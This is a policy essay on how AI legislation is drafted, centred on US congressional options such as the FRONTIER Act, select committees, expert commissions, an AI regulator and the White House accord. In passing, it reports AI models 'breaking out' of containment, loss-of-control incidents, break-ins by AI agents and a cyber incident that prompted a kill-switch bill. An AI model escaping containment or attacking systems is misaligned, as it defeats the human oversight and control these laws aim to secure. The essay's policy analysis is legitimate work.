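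China's government has moved away from a general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law to be submitted to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws. The 2025 plan left it out and mentioned only advancing legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. By the end of 2025, the Standing Committee had received no draft. It had instead added one article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article covers research support, ethics and risk monitoring, and took effect on 1 January 2026.

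Officials most likely retreated because they didn't want to burden Chinese companies competing with American ones. They also had less need for a general law, because agencies could already issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued such rules on generative AI in July 2023, three months after publishing a draft for comment. A second rule, on labelling AI-generated content, has applied since September 2025.

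### How much of the experts' text survived

The Chinese drafts are the most complete texts of the three but have had the least visible effect, and none of their wording has become law. Brazil's Senate kept the structure and most of the list of rights that the jurists proposed, but the bill is still in the second chamber and has no legal force. California's experts wrote no statutory language, but companies have had to comply with a version of their advice since January 2026.

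This order probably reflects politics more than the value of a finished draft. In California, the person who asked for the advice also decided whether the bill became law. In China, most of the people the scholars were writing for had not asked for advice. Brazil's Senate asked the jurists for a draft and passed the resulting bill, but the Chamber had not asked for one, and the jurists' bill was meant to replace the Chamber's own. Luísa Canziani, the deputy who chairs the special committee now considering the jurists' bill, was the rapporteur for the Chamber's bill in 2021.

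## The US Congress: the options on the table and their precedents

Congress has held hearings and expert forums on frontier AI since 2023 but has not passed a law on it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their senators are already debating how to set guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, expects his party to hold 56 seats at most. President Trump can also veto whatever passes. Any bill, whoever drafts it, therefore needs some Republican support.

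The proposals differ mainly in how much power they would give to someone other than the members themselves.

| Option | Who gets power, and of what kind |
|---|---|
| A bill from the existing committees | Under the leading bill, a Commerce Department official makes binding rules within limits that Congress sets |
| A select or joint committee | Legislators propose text if their chamber lets them, and otherwise only advise |
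| A temporary expert commission | Experts advise or propose text |
| A standing AI regulator | Appointed commissioners make binding rules |
| The White House accord | Companies accept voluntary standards, without Congress |
| An expert office inside Congress | Staff advise |

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from the ordinary committee system. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. House leaders referred it to two committees (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

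The sponsors had published a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the draft and narrowed the override. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had objected to the draft, then endorsed the bill. Publishing a draft and listening to critics was enough, without a commission, as it had been with the German lease rule.

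The bill applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office lists duties that increase with the developer's revenue and AI spending. Every frontier developer would publish a report when it releases a model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government. The spending test partly addresses the concern of California's experts that a company with low revenue could build a powerful model.

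Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write rules on what a safety framework must contain, how to license verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. This is close to the capped delegation that economists recommend. The official could also raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The thresholds therefore serve to single out the largest developers. If better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, Congress would have to pass another act to cover them.

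The bill is weaker on how much risk is too much. It defines an acceptable level of mitigation as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the verifier judges whether a company has reached it. A private firm hired by the developer would thus weigh lives against economic gains. Under Christiano's division of labor, elected politicians should make that choice. The sponsors seem to have seen part of the problem, because they ask Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

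The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules show the benefit of drafting later. They would count a loss of control as a critical safety incident even if it hurt no one, whereas California's SB 53 requires death or injury. The sponsors introduced the bill just after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out, so they could see what California's definition missed. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, still wanted explicit language on containing models.

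The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. That would probably block much of what Newsom's advisers recommended in November. Trahan put forward revisions the same month. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Rival bills

Other bills are narrower. A House committee approved Obernolte's separate bill to give the federal AI testing center a statutory basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a dangerous system. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*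 (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. SB 1047 would have imposed the same requirement in 2024.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed party leaders in September for a vote on their own bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Maria Cantwell released a framework for frontier AI soon afterwards. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, objects that a federal law will help only if it replaces state laws. Bullock made the opposite complaint about the House draft, so even a compromise on the rules for AI models could still fail over whether to replace state laws.

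Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, worked on another draft with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on it before the public had seen it. This resembles the complaint about the EU code, except that here advocacy groups also had the draft.

### A committee only for AI

In a letter published on 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper asked Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the rivals to lead the new majority, to consider a select committee on AI that would add to the work of the existing committees, not replace them (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen has also proposed one. Ben Ray Luján wants a bipartisan panel to coordinate policy, according to Keith (2026) in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Senator Gallego has asked for a bipartisan committee from the first day of the new Congress, according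 to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

Others want the two chambers to work together. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues for such a committee on the ground that AI systems doing AI research are an urgent danger. Newsweek reports that Elissa Slotkin's model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946.

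Senator Cruz objects to a select committee. He chairs the Commerce Committee, which would have to share its jurisdiction, and chairs of standing committees usually dislike new committees for this reason. Cantwell and other Democrats on the existing committees may feel the same way once they are in charge.

Two precedents suggest that a select committee's effect on legislation depends mostly on whether it can send bills to the floor. In June 2002 the House set up a nine-member select committee to assemble a bill for a Department of Homeland Security from the recommendations of the standing committees. The House passed the bill less than six weeks later. The House select committee on the climate crisis, which Democrats created in 2019, held hearings and published a plan of more than 500 pages, but it could not write legislation. Republicans ended it when they took control of the House in 2023.

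The atomic energy committee is a less reassuring precedent than its admirers suggest. It had nine members from each chamber, could report bills to both, and over three decades became more expert than almost any other committee in Congress. It also became a champion of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A small group of legislators who work on one technology for years, mostly with the people who build it, can come to favor the industry, as critics fear expert commissions will. A frontier AI committee would deal with even fewer companies.

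### A temporary commission

Baird, a former head of the Markle Foundation, wants Congress to set up a public-private commission and give it six months to produce a first report. Its members would include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and of business, AI developers among them. It would answer four questions:

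- What is the federal government's role, and what capabilities must it build?
- What do developers and deployers owe the public, and how should the government enforce it?
- How should companies, agencies and allies share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Answering these policy questions would leave most of the drafting still to do. Baird also wants some steps taken immediately, without waiting for the commission, such as putting independent reviewers inside the companies.

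Cruz's own commission would be much more modest. His bill with Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, would appoint 17 experts in fields such as philosophy, religion, medicine and technology to advise Congress until 2032. The commission would get $2 million a year, roughly a fifth of what the Law Commission of England and Wales spends. States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) quotes the bioethicist Vardit Ravitsky, who supports the idea but wants AI developers to take part because the discussion would be "very limited" without them. The bill went to Cruz's committee in July.

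Congress has considered a commission before. *Bipartisan bill proposes blue ribbon panel* (2023), from Representative Lieu's office, describes a 20-member commission, with ten members chosen by each party, that would write three reports over two years. Congress never passed the bill. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the Senate instead held nine forums with more than 150 experts, which led to a 31-page roadmap. A House task force led by Representative Obernolte added 89 recommendations in December 2024. If the 2023 commission had started on time, it would have finished in 2025, before the first break-ins by AI agents.

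### How earlier commissions fared

| Commission | Time to report | What happened to its proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Hart–Rudman Commission | About 2½ years | Its main proposal became law only after the attacks it had warned of |
| 9/11 Commission | 20 months | The largest reform became law in 5 months; 9 of 41 proposals were unfinished in 2011 |
| National Security Commission on AI | About 2½ years | Congress adopted many early proposals; there seems to be no agreed count |
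| 2005 base-closure commission | Under 4 months | The whole list took effect |

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 to explain the attacks and recommend ways to prevent others. It had five members from each party, and six of the ten had been governors or members of Congress, so its members were experienced politicians more than technical experts. Its unanimous report appeared in July 2004, and by December Congress had created a single director over the intelligence agencies, as the report proposed.

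The commissioners then raised private money to keep lobbying, and in December 2005 they graded the government's response. Only 13 of their 41 recommendations earned an A or a B, while 17 earned a D or an F. Congress passed a second large act in 2007, after Democrats had won control with a promise to carry out the remaining recommendations. The commissioners had an interest in the result, but graders trying to look successful would not have invented such low marks for their own proposals.

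The 9/11 Commission had several advantages that an AI commission might lack. Nearly 3,000 people had died, their families campaigned in Washington, and the report came out months before a presidential election. Even so, Congress resisted the recommendation that affected Congress itself. The commissioners wanted a single powerful committee to oversee intelligence, and suggested the old atomic energy committee as one model. Members declined to give up their seats on the existing committees, which is a bad sign for Slotkin's plan.

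Baird's other precedent, the Aspin–Brown Commission on intelligence after the Cold War, reported in 1996. Congress did not act on most of the commission's ideas for stronger central management of the agencies until the reforms of 2004.

The Hart–Rudman Commission is the clearest case of a warning that legislators ignored. The Pentagon set it up in 1998 to review national security, under two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. In 1999 it predicted that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers." Its last report, in early 2001, made 50 recommendations, the most prominent of which was a homeland security agency. In March a congressman introduced a bill to create the agency, but it had not advanced by the time of the September 11 attacks. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, only after the attacks had proved the warning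 right. The commission still shaped the response, because it had given legislators a worked-out proposal to use. That benefit alone might justify an AI commission.

### The commission that already studied AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in the 2018 defense bill to advise on developing AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the 15-member commission, which also included the head of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. Its final report, in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and went beyond advice by including draft legislative text.

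The National Security Commission on AI succeeded in Congress because committee leaders had appointed most of its members, and those committees write the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. The commission could attach its early proposals to that bill. Its largest request, to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, did much worse. The Senate's 2024 roadmap endorsed the figure, but Congress has not come close to spending that much.

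The commission also offers little evidence of how experts would draft regulation. Most of its proposals were to spend money or reorganize government, and few would have restricted companies that its members ran or advised. It resisted opening its records and meetings until a privacy group sued and won. An expert body with this membership would face a much harder test if Congress asked it to write duties for its members' employers.

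### The base-closure commissions

The military wanted to close surplus bases in the 1980s, but members of Congress protected the ones in their districts, and almost no major base closed for a decade. Congress created a process to overcome this resistance in 1988 and repeated it in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. Under the later rounds, the defense secretary proposed a list using published criteria, and an independent commission reviewed it in public and could change it. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days.

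All five base-closure lists took effect. In 2005 the commission accepted 119 of the Pentagon's 190 recommendations unchanged and 45 with amendments, and the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the resulting list. Members could vote to save their local bases and blame the commission when they lost.

Congress let the list of base closures through but blocked the D.C. criminal code under a similar procedure, so the closures are weaker support for the economists' case for binding votes than they appear. The outcomes probably differed because of who stood to lose. Most members' districts had escaped closures, so a majority was happy to accept the list, whereas nobody with a full vote in Congress represented the people who wanted the new D.C. code. An AI law would be closer to the base closures, since its costs would fall on a few companies in a few states. But a military town has only its own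 representative to plead for it, while an AI company can donate to campaigns everywhere.

Members had also agreed that the country had too many military bases before they limited their own power over which ones to close, so the base-closure commission only had to choose them. Congress has no such agreement on AI. Some senators want to ban self-improving systems, while others want light rules. Congress would follow the precedent more closely if it settled the aims first and then let a commission propose a list of tests or thresholds, which Congress could reject only as a whole.

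Full adoption did not guarantee a good result either. The cost of the 2005 round of base closures rose from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion, and the expected savings over 20 years fell by nearly three-quarters. The method gets unpopular decisions through, but members of Congress remember them and have since refused the Pentagon's requests for another round.

### A regulator that makes its own rules

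The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, wants Congress to create a permanent AI agency. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he suggests a five-member commission with the power to make rules, investigate, demand reports and impose fines. It could issue emergency orders, and would usually have to weigh costs against benefits. He is unsure whether it should license models or take its funding from the companies. An earlier bill, from Senator Michael Bennet in 2023, would have created a commission with power over the algorithms of large digital platforms, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senator Bennet Proposes Federal Commission to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

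Sunstein would like the agency to be independent, meaning that a president could not dismiss its members over policy. The Supreme Court had allowed such protection since 1935, but he writes that it has now almost entirely stopped doing so, except for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few other agencies. As a result, he writes, Congress probably can't create an independent AI regulator. A president could instead publicly promise not to fire members without cause, but no court would enforce the promise.

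The main argument for letting experts decide is weaker if a president can replace them at will. Their bias will then change with each election, and a Congress that delegates to them is largely delegating to the president. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act accept this, since its under secretary answers to the commerce secretary, but they limit the president's influence by fixing the thresholds and definitions in the statute.

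In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that commissioners appointed by congressional leaders could not make binding rules, because only officers appointed as the Constitution prescribes may do so. A commission with sitting legislators, as Baird describes, could therefore advise or propose rules but not issue binding ones. The base-closure laws avoided this problem by having the president nominate the commissioners and approve the list of closures.

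Courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' expertise on what a law means. From 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court required them to decide the meaning themselves. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so clearly. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it has to be especially clear when the stakes for the country are large.

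The FRONTIER Act's explicit powers to set minimum requirements and raise thresholds would probably hold up in court. But if there were a dispute over whether an incident amounted to a "loss of control", a judge who may know nothing about AI would decide it. Under the older doctrine, Congress could write a vague term and rely on agency specialists to refine it later, but now it needs the specialists' help while it is drafting the law.

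### The White House accord

Meanwhile, President Trump signed an accord directly with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. The White House set a timetable for it on 3 December, Reuters reported. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January, four weeks into the new Congress.

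The accord is much faster than any bill, and it includes the outside audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53. But it is voluntary, Congress did not write it, and the next president could drop it, as Trump dropped Executive Order 14110. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) discusses a related voluntary document that the White House and the companies released that autumn. He welcomes it as a step toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open.

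Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making them and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. The promises may have a larger effect on how Congress drafts its bill. If the January standards are the only detailed text available when committees start work, legislators may well copy them, much as state legislators copy model bills. Members would then need their own experts to tell whether the standards are too weak.

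### Experts on the payroll of Congress

Congress used to have its own experts on new technologies in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to carry out studies requested by its committees. Twelve members of Congress governed the office, six from each chamber and equal numbers from each party. For each major study, the staff assembled an outside panel of specialists and interest groups. The staff's reports set out options and their likely consequences, generally without recommending one. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from polygraph tests to acid rain.

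This is a good design by the standards of the advice models, because an office under both parties should have less of a stake in the outcome than a commission that includes company executives. The staff also described options instead of choosing among them, which left the goals to elected members. The office's supporters credited one of its studies, on the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers, with saving $368 million. The office's annual budget was about $22 million in its last years.

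The Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995. Republicans had won both chambers the year before on a promise to shrink government, and they cut Congress's own staff as an example, including a third of the House's committee staff. Critics also thought the office's studies took too long, often more than a year, and some still resented a 1984 paper that doubted President Reagan's missile defense plans. Equal control by both parties did not protect the office once the majority decided it could do without the advice. A two-year study would also be too slow for frontier AI.

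Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the 1972 act that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. A 2019 review ordered by Congress recommended strengthening Congress's existing research and audit agencies and adding a science adviser's office, rather than simply reviving the old one. The audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, had already started a technology team that year, and the team has since grown to more than 100 people.

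Congress could reopen the office without agreeing on what the rules should be, and running it would probably cost less per year than a large AI company spends on lobbying. Meta spent slightly more on federal lobbying in 2025 than the office used to cost per year, without adjusting for inflation. The office would not settle senators' disagreements over a pause or state laws. Its staff could read a company's test results and tell a drafting attorney whether a definition covers the incidents it should, but only if Congress hired people who understand frontier models and paid enough to keep them.
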